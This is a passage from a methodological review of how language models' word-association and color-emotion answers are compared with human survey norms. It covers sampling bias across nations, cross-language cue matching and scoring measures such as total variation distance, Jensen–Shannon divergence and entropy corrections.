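The other languages have the same problem. A typical German cue has answers from about eight speakers of the Swiss and Liechtenstein variety and fewer than two of the Austrian one. Most respondents in the Dutch norms are Belgian. *Emotions in “the world”*, a comparison of anger and shame in two countries, used the American part of the English data and the Belgian part of the Dutch data. It excluded people from other countries, such as the Netherlands, and kept 63,729 Belgians, roughly nine-tenths of the Dutch-language sample. A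 model that accurately answered as someone from Amsterdam would therefore match these norms poorly.

Who is represented in the norms matters more if groups differ widely in their associations. *Exploring demographic differences in a large-scale study of Spanish word association norms* (Blanco-Gomez, De Deyne and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a million responses from 20,000 Spanish speakers to 5,000 cues. Between 12% and 18% of cue-response pairs varied systematically with age, gender or nationality. The lack of such variation in more than 80% of pairs could support the shared-meaning view, but the true share that varies is probably higher. The data contain only about 67 people per cue, assuming three responses each, so a rare answer would have to be very unevenly distributed across groups for the difference to show.

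### Matching cues across languages

Comparing two languages requires deciding which cues are equivalent, and translation often doesn't settle this. Aeschbach and colleagues translate the German cue *Kälte* as *cold*. *Kälte* is a noun for low temperature, but *cold* is also an adjective and the name of an illness, which is *Erkältung* in German. English speakers who answer *flu* have understood the cue in a sense that the German word lacks, so the two sets of answers would differ even if both groups had identical associations with winter.

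Responses are also hard to match across languages. The top ten Slovene responses include both *delo* (work) and *služba* (job), whereas the Mandarin word 工作 can mean either. A researcher has to decide whether to count these as two answers or one, and the decision changes how similar the languages appear.

Other answers depend on the sound of a word or on something only local people would know. In Vintar and Javoršek's examples, one Slovene participant answered *resnica* (truth) with *ni plenica* (no diaper), which rhymes. Another answered *srečen* (happy) with *vrvica* (string), probably thinking of the Slovenian film *Sreča na vrvici*. Both answers look random in English translation. A difference between two languages' norms can come from the language itself, as with the rhyme, or from the culture, as with the film.

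The cue lists differ between languages. The project starts with a set of words and then adds common responses as new cues, so each list depends partly on what its speakers answered. A cue's translation may therefore be missing from another language's list. Abramski and colleagues also used nearly 12,000 cues from the English list for their model-generated norms.

One remedy is to keep only cues that have a close translation and a single main sense. Many of these would be concrete nouns, such as names of animals or tools, which could bias the comparison towards agreement. Durstewitz found that English speakers' associations were somewhat more alike for concrete concepts than for abstract ones, with a correlation of 0.17 across 7,619 concepts. Cultural differences may be more interesting for words such as *freedom* or *shame*, but these are harder to translate.

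Another option is to choose the words in advance and use the same ones in every country. Aeschbach and colleagues cite a dataset from 14 countries that covers 62 words, including color and emotion terms, in seven languages. This avoids mismatched word lists, but translations can still differ in meaning, and 62 words is a very small vocabulary. A third approach avoids translation by comparing countries that share a language, such as Argentina and Uruguay. Any differences are then hard to attribute to vocabulary, apart from regional synonyms such as *pileta* and *piscina*, which both mean swimming pool. Laurino and colleagues merged such synonyms before comparing the countries.

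### What a narrow sample can still test

Defenders of the norms can reply that even a narrow sample varies a great deal, and that a model can fail to reproduce even that variation. Durstewitz gives some evidence. For 25 sensitive concepts, including some related to violence and mental health, the distances between people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between 20 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. He sampled the model at temperature 0.7, which may account for part of the gap.

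Durstewitz tested whether people further apart in age gave more different answers about 25 social and economic concepts, and found a significant relationship for ten, including *ethnicity* and *education*. Distance from the equator was significantly related to answers for six of 25 concepts about climate and nature, including *insect* and *hail*. No correlation was much above 0.20. Age and latitude are crude measures of experience, but the results suggest that people with similar backgrounds still give many different answers.

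Adding the missing people would usually increase the variation. Entropy, written H, is a measure of spread that is zero when everyone gives the same answer. Suppose that people like those in the sample make up a share w of the population and answer according to the distribution P_A, while everyone else answers according to P_B. Then:

H(w·P_A + (1 − w)·P_B) ≥ w·H(P_A) + (1 − w)·H(P_B)

If people missing from the sample vary among themselves at least as much as the people in it, the whole population varies at least as much as the sample. A model that varies less than the sample therefore also varies less than the population. This argument can fail only if the missing people give more uniform answers than the sample does. They might, because highly educated volunteers may know more words and so give a wider range of responses.

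The reply therefore supports using the norms to detect a model whose answers are too uniform. But a model that passes has matched a sample of mostly American, mostly female graduates, which is no evidence that it matches Nigerians or people who left school at 16. A model that represents such people well could even score worse, because answers that are common among them but absent from the sample would count as errors. Reweighting the sample cannot fix this, because it cannot add answers from people who never took part.

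## How much national difference the color surveys contain

Countries are hard to compare in the word norms because the cue lists differ between languages and most places have only a few answers to each cue. A color survey can avoid both problems because the list of colors is short enough for every participant to complete. In the International Color-Emotion Association Survey, psychologists at the University of Lausanne in Switzerland and their collaborators abroad ask people in many countries which emotions they connect with the same 12 colors.

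Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations Are Further Shaped by Linguistic and Geographic Proximity*, analyzed answers from 4,598 people in 30 nations, who spoke 22 native languages. Each nation's associations correlated with those of the other nations at 0.88 on average, and the researchers concluded that such associations may be a human universal. That average still leaves room for large national differences on particular colors, so color may still be useful for testing whether a model knows how cultures differ. However, a model can reach a correlation of 0.88 without knowing any of those differences.

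### What the participants did

Participants saw 12 color terms one at a time in random order (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, turquoise, purple, pink, brown, black, grey and white). Each term appeared with the Geneva Emotion Wheel, which has 20 emotions around its edge, such as joy, pride, guilt and disgust. Participants rated the intensity of each emotion they associated with the color by clicking one of five circles of increasing size. They could mark as many emotions as they liked, or none, and on average they marked about three per color, from 2.25 for brown to 3.84 for red. Before starting, they had to show that they understood the wheel by correcting an imaginary participant's answers.

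Each person answered for all 240 color-emotion pairs. Unlike the word norms, the color data therefore let researchers study how one person's associations fit together across all the cues, which matters for the stronger form of the variation view. The data do not show whether a person would give the same answers again.

For their main analysis, Jonauskaite and colleagues ignored intensity and coded each emotion as 1 if the participant had marked it and 0 if not. They then estimated the share of people in each nation who connected each color with each emotion. The most common associations across the 30 nations were red with love (66%), black with sadness (53%) and red with anger (48%). About a third of people did not make even the most common association, and people were almost evenly split over whether red goes with anger. These shares are of similar size across nations, but people within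 each nation can still disagree a great deal.

### What the 0.88 compares

Jonauskaite and colleagues calculated one correlation for each nation n:

r_n = correlation between p_n and W_n, across the 240 pairs

Here p_n is the list of the nation's 240 shares, and W_n is the average of the same shares in the other 29 nations. The results ranged from 0.684 for Egypt to 0.941 for Spain, with a mean of 0.88.

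A correlation of this kind rises when nations agree about which pairs are common and which are rare, and many pairs are rare almost everywhere. Only 3% of people connect grey with joy, for example, and the worldwide share is below 10% for more than 100 of the 240 pairs. Two nations can agree on all of these rare pairs and still differ sharply on a few other pairs that matter to both.

When Jonauskaite and colleagues compared pairs of nations directly, the average correlation fell to 0.781. The most similar pair was France and Switzerland, at 0.951, and the Swiss participants were all French speakers. The least similar pair was the Netherlands and Azerbaijan, at 0.501. Nations resemble the average more than they resemble one another because averaging 29 nations cancels out most of their peculiarities and most of the chance variation in their samples.

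Agreement between nations also depends on the color. The average correlation with the other nations was 0.925 for pink but only 0.659 for purple. Egypt's correlation for yellow was −0.20, so the emotions that other nations connect with yellow were, if anything, slightly less common in Egypt than other emotions.

The "worldwide" average also leans toward Europe, because Jonauskaite and colleagues gave every nation equal weight and classified 17 of the 30 as European. The seven nations with the lowest correlations (Egypt, Nigeria, Azerbaijan, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Georgia) are all outside Europe, so a sample spread more evenly over the world would probably have produced a figure below 0.88.

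### Where nations differ

The supplement to the study gives all 240 shares for each nation. Some are far from the average:

| Nation | Participants | Association | Share in that nation | Average of the other 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 209 | yellow with joy | 5% | 52% |
| Nigeria | 127 | red with fear | 67% | 15% |
| Greece | 275 | purple with sadness | 44% | 17% |
| China | 163 | white with sadness | 30% | 13% |

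Jonauskaite and colleagues suggest that mourning customs explain two of these. People in China commonly wear white at funerals, and Greeks sometimes wear dark purple in mourning. Climate may help explain the Egyptian result. *A comparative analysis of colour-emotion associations* (Jonauskaite, Epicoco and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier study from the project found that people nearer the equator, especially in dry countries, associate yellow with joy less than people in colder and rainier countries do.

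The Chinese figure also shows how a model could exaggerate a real difference. Chinese participants associated white with sadness more than twice as often as participants elsewhere, but only 30% of them did so. A model that made the association every time it answered as a Chinese person would turn the difference into a stereotype. To match the norms, it would have to make the association at the same rate as the participants.

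### Guessing a person's nation

National averages can be similar even when individual answers contain many clues about where someone comes from. Jonauskaite and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labeled examples how to separate groups, to identify each person's nation from their 240 ratings, including intensity. They divided the 4,410 people with complete ratings into ten parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other nine.

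The program identified the correct nation for 34.4% of people. Always guessing Azerbaijan, the nation with the most participants, would have been right for 9.7%. When the researchers shuffled the nation labels at random, the program could no longer tell nations apart.

This result is compatible with the 0.88 because 240 answers together can reveal a good deal about nationality, even though each reveals little. Accuracy ranged from 81% for Nigerians and 70% for Chinese participants to 8% for Britons and 7% for Spaniards. The program classified British people as Americans (14%) or New Zealanders (11%) more often than as British. A language model that confused British and American associations would thus be making a mistake that is hard to avoid given the human data.

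Some of the clues may have little to do with color. Finns, Lithuanians and New Zealanders marked more emotions than average for colors in general, while Azerbaijanis and Egyptians marked fewer. The program could use such habits to identify a nation even if people there had the same relative preferences as everyone else. It could also pick up quirks in how the emotion words were translated. But translation cannot explain everything, because Nigerians took the survey in English, as the British, Americans and New Zealanders did, and were still the easiest to identify.

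Jonauskaite and colleagues then asked whether nearby nations, or nations with related languages, had more similar associations. For each of the 435 pairs of nations, they took a published measure of how closely the two languages are related and calculated the distance in kilometers between the places where most people live. Similarity decreased with both linguistic distance (standardized coefficient −0.37) and geographic distance (−0.13). Together, the two distances explained about 15% of the variation in similarity. The result was almost the same when the researchers measured similarity by how often the program confused two nations.

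The link with language has at least two possible causes. Speakers of related languages often share history and customs, and speakers of the same language also read the same words in the survey. The other 85% of the variation includes chance differences between samples and any cultural differences that do not follow language or distance.

### A model that knows only the average

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer as a person from each of the 30 nations in turn, and the model returns the worldwide average every time. Its answers will correlate with the national data at about 0.88, the figure Jonauskaite and colleagues found when they compared the national data with the worldwide average. It hardly matters whether the average includes the nation under test, since leaving out any one nation barely changes it.

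This model would also beat one that had learned a single nation perfectly. A model that gave one country's exact shares for every other country would score about 0.78 on those countries, the typical correlation between two nations. A model that scored 0.85 would still do worse than the average, so that score would not be good evidence of cultural knowledge.

A better test removes what nations have in common before comparing anything. For each nation and each pair of a color c and an emotion e, the researcher subtracts the average of the other nations:

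human difference: d_n(c, e) = p_n(c, e) − W_n(c, e)

model difference: k_n(c, e) = m_n(c, e) − M_n(c, e)

Here m_n is the model's share when it answers as nation n, and M_n is the average of its shares for the other 29 nations. The test is whether k_n correlates with d_n. For yellow with joy in Egypt, the human difference is 0.05 − 0.52 = −0.47. For red with fear in Nigeria, it is 0.67 − 0.15 = +0.52. A model that has learned these differences will shift its answers down for Egypt and up for Nigeria. The model that always returns the average has a difference of zero for every nation, so it gets no credit.

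Subtracting the model's own average rather than the human average separates errors about people in general from errors about national differences. For example, a model might overstate joy by ten percentage points for every color and every nation. The subtraction removes this error, which is unrelated to whether the model can distinguish Egyptians from Finns.

The drawback is that subtraction removes the most stable part of the data and leaves all the noise. According to *International colour-emotion survey data from 30 countries* (Jonauskaite, Mohr and Dael, 2020), the project aims for only about 100 people per country or language group. The actual samples run from 65 people in Ukraine to 490 in Azerbaijan. The standard error of a share is:

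SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true share is 20%, the share in a sample of 69 people will usually be within about nine percentage points of it, and the share in a sample of 490 within about four. Many national differences are smaller than nine points.

Israel, with 69 participants, illustrates the effect of sampling error. Across the 240 pairs, the typical gap (root mean square) between the Israeli share and the average of the other nations is about 6.6 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a typical gap of about 4.1 points, so it accounts for some 38% of the squared difference. Because that part is unpredictable, even a model that perfectly predicted the true differences would have a correlation of only about 0.79 with the measured ones.

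The same figures show that the uncorrected test is insensitive to national differences. The worldwide average correlates with the Israeli data at 0.895, and a perfect model would reach about 0.96, so knowing everything that makes Israelis different would raise a model's correlation by only about 0.06.

Larger samples would help most. With the existing data, a researcher can pool the differences from all 30 nations into one test, which averages out much of the noise but no longer shows which nations' differences the model reproduces. A researcher can also test only the largest differences, such as those for Egypt and Nigeria, which are far too large to be due to chance. But chance has probably exaggerated some of the most extreme of the 7,200 national shares, so it would be safer to select them using half of the participants and test the model against the other half.

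### Color terms and color patches

The survey uses color words such as *red* instead of showing the colors, so common phrases can influence the answers. In English, *feeling blue* means being sad, whereas in German *blau* can mean drunk. In the 2020 data, 70% of New Zealanders associated blue with sadness, compared with 17% of Germans.

The idiom cannot fully explain the connection, because 58% of Finns made it in Finnish and only 9% of Nigerians made it in English. Still, a high share for a color term may come from the language, experience of the color, or both, and the survey results do not show which.

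Translation also complicates comparisons between countries. The Russian version translates *turquoise* as *goluboy*, the ordinary word for light blue, so Russians were answering about a different and much more familiar color. The German version translates *sadness* as *Trauer*, which also means mourning. Of the German participants, 86% connected black with *Trauer*, compared with an average of 51% elsewhere for sadness and its translations. Germans may connect black with sadness more than others do, or they may have been thinking of mourning. A model answering in English as a German might not reproduce this difference even if it represents Germans' color associations accurately.

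Patches avoid some of these problems, but one term covers many shades. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 patches in Kazakh, Russian or English. The patches were shades of red, yellow and green at three levels of saturation and two of intensity. People called a light, highly saturated yellow patch yellow 94% of the time, but did so only 4% of the time for a yellow of medium saturation and medium intensity. Common names for yellow shades included brown, mustard and grey. Over all shades, responses matched the intended category 66% of the time for green, 46% for red and 39% for yellow. These figures come from strict counting, in which *lime* and *salad* did not count as green.

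A participant who reads *yellow* has to imagine a shade, and people in different countries may imagine different ones. The problem is smaller if most people think of a clear, typical example. Jonauskaite and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which color terms and the best examples of those colors had similar emotional associations.

Color terms are a fairer comparison than color patches for a language model that handles only text, because the model and the participants receive the same cue. But such a model could learn that blue goes with sadness from the phrase *feeling blue*, without any information about how people respond to the color. A match on color terms is therefore mainly evidence about word associations, and only secondarily about color. Using patches doesn't settle what people feel either, and Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023) leave to future research whether these associations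 reflect people's actual emotions when they see a color.

### Later data and missing countries

The main follow-up, the 2023 study, has 7,393 participants aged 16 to 88 from 31 countries, and 46% of its data had already appeared in earlier papers. The researchers recruited more older people to test whether associations change with age. The age groups' patterns of association had an average similarity of 0.97, although older people connected colors with fewer emotions, and those emotions were more positive and more intense.

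The new study added Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Japan, Latvia and the Philippines. It left out Belgium, Egypt, Finland, Georgia, Iran and New Zealand, so it lacks the nation that differed most from the others in 2020. Samples range from 74 people in Croatia to 595 in Greece, and the British sample grew from 156 to 289.

Researchers can test models against several public datasets from the project. Jonauskaite, Wicker and colleagues (2019) released each participant's intensity ratings for every color, so researchers can study variation between individuals. Jonauskaite, Mohr and Dael published the 30-nation data in July 2020, and the data for the 2023 study are also open. *International colour-emotion survey data on yellow-joy associations in 55 countries* covers more countries but only one association. Researchers could use it to test whether a model can identify where people associate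 yellow with joy, but not to test the other 239 color-emotion pairs.

The two main studies still leave out large parts of the world. Nigeria is the only sub-Saharan African country in either, and Colombia is the only South American one. Neither includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Turkey or Ethiopia. The 2023 study has 103 people from India and 275 from the Philippines, but they took the survey in English, so their answers cannot show how people respond to color terms in Hindi or Tagalog.

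Within each country, the researchers and their local collaborators found volunteers through university announcements, e-mail, social media and personal contacts. Participants had to be able to read and use a website, although some older people had help with the website. Only 24% of participants in the 2020 study were men, but this imbalance probably matters less than in the word norms, because men's and women's average patterns correlated at 0.987. In the same study, 82% said that color was important in their lives, which may be a higher share than in the general population. The effect of education or income is harder to judge, since the 2023 study did not record participants' socioeconomic status.

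Internet access could also make nations look more alike than they are. Jonauskaite and colleagues note that their results may partly reflect a globalized world, in which people online see the same images and symbols, and they call for data from small-scale societies. The survey is least likely to reach people who are offline, and language models are also least likely to have learned these people's associations because they learn largely from online text.

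## How a model's answers are compared with people's

For each cue, a norm gives a table of human answers. To compare a model with people, a researcher makes a second table from the model's answers, decides which answers count as the same, and calculates how much the two tables differ. Choices at each step can change the result.

### Getting a distribution from a model

Researchers who study word associations in models mostly sample a model repeatedly and treat each call as one person. Rodriguez and colleagues made 100 calls per cue word. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) made 126 calls for each of 5,000 nouns and asked for five words per call.

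If researchers ask for several words at once and pool the answers, they limit the share any one word can reach. A list of five different words can contain *sand* only once, so *sand* makes up at most 20% of the pooled answers, even for a model that always lists it first. Pooled human norms have a similar limit. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the English Small World of Words data that combines each person's three responses, so no answer can go much above a third. Comparing pooled answers with first answers would create a gap even if people and models had the same associations. Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this by using only first responses from both people and models.

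A researcher can also read the model's token probabilities directly instead of treating each call as a person. This gives a single distribution for the whole population, free of sampling noise. The method is simple in a multiple-choice survey, where the model only picks a letter, but harder in free association, where a word may consist of several tokens. If a model splits *sandcastle* into *sand* and *castle*, the probability of the first token covers both *sand* and *sandcastle*, and the researcher has to look one token further to separate them. Some models' probabilities are also unavailable. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejects requests for token probabilities and that Anthropic does not provide them. Rodriguez and colleagues cite both multi-token words and limited access as reasons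 for using repeated prompts instead.

With persona prompts, the spread of answers comes partly from differences between personas and partly from chance variation between calls. The researcher also chooses the mix of personas, and a set that is half men will be a poor match for the German norms, in which 71% of participants are women.

Finally, a researcher can ask the model to state the whole distribution, for example as a percentage for each answer. The reply is then more like a forecast of a poll than one simulated person's answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, also tried a hybrid in which the model writes 30 answers in a row. Each answer can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can balance the list, which it cannot do across separate calls.

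Stated distributions are hard to use for free association because the model has to supply the list of answers as well as their shares. Rare answers would probably be represented least accurately. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the options in a survey question, the counts tended to be multiples of 25 or 50, whereas an answer that one person in a hundred gives should get a count of 10.

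Asking a model to state the distribution of people's answers also tests something different from distributional pluralism, because a model could describe that distribution correctly without its own answers following it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when asked to state them than when their answers were sampled, so a good score with one method does not guarantee a good score with the other.

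### Why a hundred calls are not a hundred people

Doubling the number of people in a norm reduces the sampling error, because each new person is another draw from the population. Doubling the number of calls to a model gives a better estimate of the model's own distribution, but doesn't correct it if it differs from people's. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that a large number of simulated answers can therefore look precise and still be biased.

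Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's error as a number of people. A model is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the shares found by asking r people chosen at random. If p(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and q(y) is the model's share, then:

r = [1 − Σ_y p(y)²] ÷ Σ_y (q(y) − p(y))²

The numerator is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers, and the denominator is the model's squared error. Bang and colleagues average both over many questions, because a single question is not a reliable test of a model. On the single cue *beach*, Qwen2.5-32B answered *sand* in all hundred calls, while 53% of people gave one of 29 other words. By this formula, Qwen's hundred calls are as accurate as a sample of between two and three people, no matter how the 53% are divided among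 those words.

On 961 survey questions, Bang and colleagues found that each of 16 models was as informative as a sample of between 6 and 23 respondents. Most of the models directly stated the share of people giving each answer, so their figures do not depend on the number of queries. All 16 models combined were only as informative as 25 respondents, because they made largely the same errors.

*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared models with people on phonemic fluency, a task in which participants list words that start with a given letter. Mixing models, by randomly selecting one to play each participant, still produced less varied answers than people gave, because the models used much the same vocabulary.

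### Variation within a person and between people

A model's answers can vary because its simulated people differ from one another, or because each of them answers differently from one call to the next. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked every persona the same 15 attitude questions three times in separate calls. For persona i and call t, they divided the answer to a question into three parts:

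answer_it = overall mean + u_i + e_it

Here u_i is how far persona i's answers usually lie from the mean, and e_it is the part that changes from call to call. Stable differences between personas made up 82.5% of the variance in the model's answers, so the personas acted like distinct individuals.

However, the descriptions determined the model's answers much more than they determined people's. They explained only 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers. Repeated calls to GPT-5-mini with the same description produced only 12% as much variation as the descriptions left unexplained in people. Two people with the same age, education and values often disagree, and repeated calls reproduce little of that disagreement. Some of the unexplained human variation may also be momentary, but it can't be separated from stable differences between people because each participant answered only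 once.

Researchers can compare how often one simulated person gives the same answer twice with how often two different simulated people agree. This comparison doesn't require averaging, which is possible for ratings but not for words. Murthy and colleagues compute a score from a similar comparison that uses pairs of color choices.

### Deciding which answers are the same

A computer treats *wave* and *waves* as different answers. Suppose eight of a hundred people answer *beach* with *wave* and six with *waves*, while a model produces *waves* 14 times in a hundred. Unless the researcher merges the two forms, the model seems to miss *wave* and overuse *waves*. But merging every singular with its plural would also combine *glass* with *glasses*, which may be different associations.

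Cleaning usually starts with simpler steps. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* describes converting human responses to lower case, trimming spaces, and removing blanks, "unknown word" entries and answers that repeat the cue. Rodriguez and colleagues also corrected spelling and dropped cues that drew no response from people or models, which left 490 of their 500 cues. The human and model answers need the same rules, because if researchers correct misspellings only in the human answers, each misspelled word in the model's answers will count as an extra association.

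Researchers also need a rule for refusals. If a model refuses to answer ten of a hundred calls, a researcher can drop the refusals, which raises every other answer's share by about 11%, or count them as an answer that few people give. Dropping them can hide a real difference. In the surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos simulated, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini put 5.1% of the general population in the "Refused" category, compared with 0.7% of real respondents.

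Cleaning can also remove whole participants from the human data. Aeschbach and colleagues excluded about 8% of their participants for giving too many phrases, repeated answers, misspellings or blanks. The models tested by Schiekiera and colleagues followed instructions much more closely, and 98.8% of the models' associations were usable. Cleaning therefore probably removes more variation from the human data than from the model's, which makes a model with uniform answers look slightly better than it is.

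### Scoring the answers to *beach*

The simplest measure is top-answer accuracy, or how often a model's most common answer is also people's most common answer. It ignores everything else in the table. Total variation distance uses all the answers:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make the model's distribution of answers match people's. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common.

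For the spread of a single table, the formula for entropy is:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

The result is in bits: 1 when two answers are equally common and 2 when four are.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave each of three models the word *beach* 100 times at a temperature of 1: Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The first two columns of figures in the table below are theirs. The other two are calculated from these, assuming 100 answers in each row. Where several values are possible, the table gives the lowest and highest.

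| | Share answering *sand* | Different answers | Entropy (bits) | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 30 | 2.9–3.6 | – |
| Mistral | 49% | 17 | 2.0–3.0 | 0.13–0.53 |
| Llama | 31% | 4 | 1.0–2.0 | 0.42–0.69 |
| Qwen | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |

Qwen's top answer, *sand*, matches people's, but its distance from people is 0.53. It overstates *sand* by 53 percentage points and never gives people's other answers, which total another 53 points. The distance is half the sum of these two differences.

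Mistral's top answer also matches people's, and its share for *sand* is only two points too high, but the other 51% of its answers are undetermined. If they overlap with people's other answers as much as possible, the distance is 0.13. It can't be lower, because Mistral gave 13 fewer distinct answers than people did, and at least one person in the hundred gave each of the answers it missed. If none of Mistral's other answers match, the distance is 0.53, the same as Qwen's. Entropy can't determine the actual distance, because it measures how answers are spread regardless of which words they are.

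Correlation would make Qwen's match to people look excellent. Across the 30 words that people gave, the correlation between Qwen's shares and the human shares is at least 0.88, and it would be close to 1 if the 29 words other than the most common one were about equally common. Both sets of shares have one high value and many low ones, so the correlation is high even though Qwen's highest share is more than twice the human one.

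Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratio between the two shares for each answer:

D(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂ [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

If a model never gives an answer that some person gave, q(y) is zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens with Qwen on *beach*, and with almost any sampled table of free associations. Putting Qwen's shares first instead gives 1.09 bits for *beach*. Researchers can avoid infinite values by adding a small probability to each missing answer, but the score then depends on the amount they add. If the 29 words that Qwen never gave are about equally common among people, assigning each a probability of 0.1% makes the divergence about 1.7 bits, while 0.01% makes it about 3.5.

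Jensen–Shannon divergence solves this problem by comparing each table with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

It is always finite, and it lies between 0 and 1 when measured in bits. Qwen's value for *beach* is 0.34. Some researchers report the square root instead, here 0.58, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

Sorensen and colleagues also mention Wasserstein distance, which counts a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one. This suits ratings, because a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. For words, researchers first have to define a distance, such as how far *sand* is from *sun*. Other measures, specific to word associations, include the standardized strength score that Rodriguez and colleagues use for typicality and the recall score of Dai and colleagues, which accounts for an answer's rank.

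Whether a model seems to match people well can depend on the measure used. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in a security survey and found consistently higher agreement under Jensen–Shannon divergence than under a chi-square score.

Simple baselines make scores easier to interpret. On the survey questions and book ratings that Meister and colleagues used, giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of people's answers, produced an average total variation distance of 0.36. Putting everything on the most common human answer did worse, at about 0.71. Free association has no fixed list of options to share out equally, but a researcher can always calculate the score for a model that gives only the most common human answer, which is the score Qwen gets for *beach*.

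### The noise floor

Even a perfect model would not have a distance of zero, because the people in a norm are only a sample. The noise floor is the distance to expect from sampling alone. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an approximate formula for the distance between a sample of n people and the population it came from:

expected TV ≈ ½ √(2 ÷ (πn)) × Σ_y √(p(y)(1 − p(y)))

For a question with four equally common answers, the formula predicts a distance of about 0.07 with 100 people and 0.15 with 20. The Slovene norms have roughly 20 people per cue. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided real survey respondents into random halves, the distances between halves were within 2% of the formula's predictions.

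Word associations have a much higher floor because they have so many rare answers. In the sample that Rodriguez and colleagues used, people gave an average of 38 different first answers per cue. In an invented example, 100 people give 38 different answers to one cue. The five most common answers come from 25, 12, 8, 5 and 4 people. Two more come from three people each, nine from two people each, and 22 from one person each. If these were the true shares in the population, the formula would give a floor of about 0.21. The expected distance between two groups of 100 people would be about 0.30 (√2 times as much), although both came from the same population. A perfect model sampled 100 times would have the same expected distance from a group of 100 people, because its answers would be another sample from that population.

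Even 0.30 is probably too low an estimate of the expected distance between the two groups, because answers given by only one person did not recur when Nelson and colleagues repeated their norms. If the 22 rarest answers here also did not recur, the expected distance would be about 0.39.

For *beach*, the formula gives a distance of 0.21 to 0.25 between two groups of 100 people, depending on how the other answers are divided. Mistral's distance could be from 0.13 to 0.53, so its answers might be as close to these people's as another group's would be, or as far from them as Qwen's are.

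Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtract the noise floor from a model's distance, but note that this overcorrects when the model's real error is large. Qwen is an extreme case. Its distance is the share of people who did not say *sand*. Sampling noise is as likely to raise this share as to lower it, so on average there is nothing to subtract. Squared error is easier to correct because sampling adds (1 − Σ_y p(y)²) ÷ n to it on average, whatever the model's answers are. Bang and colleagues subtract this amount for polls that report their sample sizes.

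### Entropy in small samples

Sampling noise makes two tables look further apart, but it makes the entropy of each table look too low. A sample of 100 people misses many of the rarer answers in a population, so the population has more spread than the sample shows. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, compare several corrections. The simplest, called Miller–Madow, is:

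corrected H = H + (K − 1) ÷ (2N)

Here K is the number of possible answers and N is the number of people. The correction is in natural units (nats), each equal to about 1.44 bits. With 38 answers and 100 people, it is 37/200 = 0.185 nats, or about 0.27 bits, which raises the entropy for the invented cue from 4.3 to 4.6 bits.

The correction is larger for a table with more answers, so it affects comparisons between people and models. For *beach*, it adds about 0.21 bits to the human entropy, 0.12 to Mistral's and nothing to Qwen's. Uncorrected figures therefore understate how much more varied people's answers are than those of a model with few answers.

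The Miller–Madow correction is still too small for free association, because researchers don't know how many answers are possible and have to use the number they observed. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) distinguishes corrections like this one, which suit a small, known set of answers, from corrections for an open-ended set. Chao and Shen's correction, which is of the second kind, uses the number of answers that occur only once to estimate how much of the population the sample has missed. For the invented cue, 22 of 100 responses occur only once, so the sample covers an estimated 78% of the population's answers by frequency, and about 22% of further people would give an answer that is not yet in the table.

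Better estimates can change a study's findings. Arora and colleagues repeated earlier research on whether a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives used to describe it. Their preferred estimator gave an effect nearly half as large as the uncorrected estimator did.

The number of different answers also depends on sample size. A model sampled 126 times will usually give more different answers than the same model sampled 55 times, so researchers should compare counts from equal numbers of people and model calls.

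### Setting a fair ceiling

A researcher can use the distance between two groups of people, rather than a formula, as the standard for a model. The researcher randomly splits the participants into two halves and measures the distance between their answers. The model then gives as many answers as there are people in one half, and the researcher compares these with the other half's answers. The researcher repeats this with many random splits. If the model's answers are as close to one half's answers as the other half's are, the model has done as well as this test can show.

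The samples must be the same size. For the invented cue, two halves of 50 people would differ by about 0.42. If a researcher read a model's probabilities directly and they differed from the full group of 100 by 0.40, the model would seem to beat the human standard, but a perfect model would differ from that group by only about 0.21.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, used equal samples to measure how much of the range of human answers models reach. The tasks included thinking of unusual uses for an object, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A person's response counted as reached if another response was close to it in meaning. Averaged over 50 random splits, one group of people reached about 89% of another group's responses. Five models reached between 35% and 47% on average, depending on the task. Measuring the models against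 100% instead of the human baseline would overstate their shortfall.

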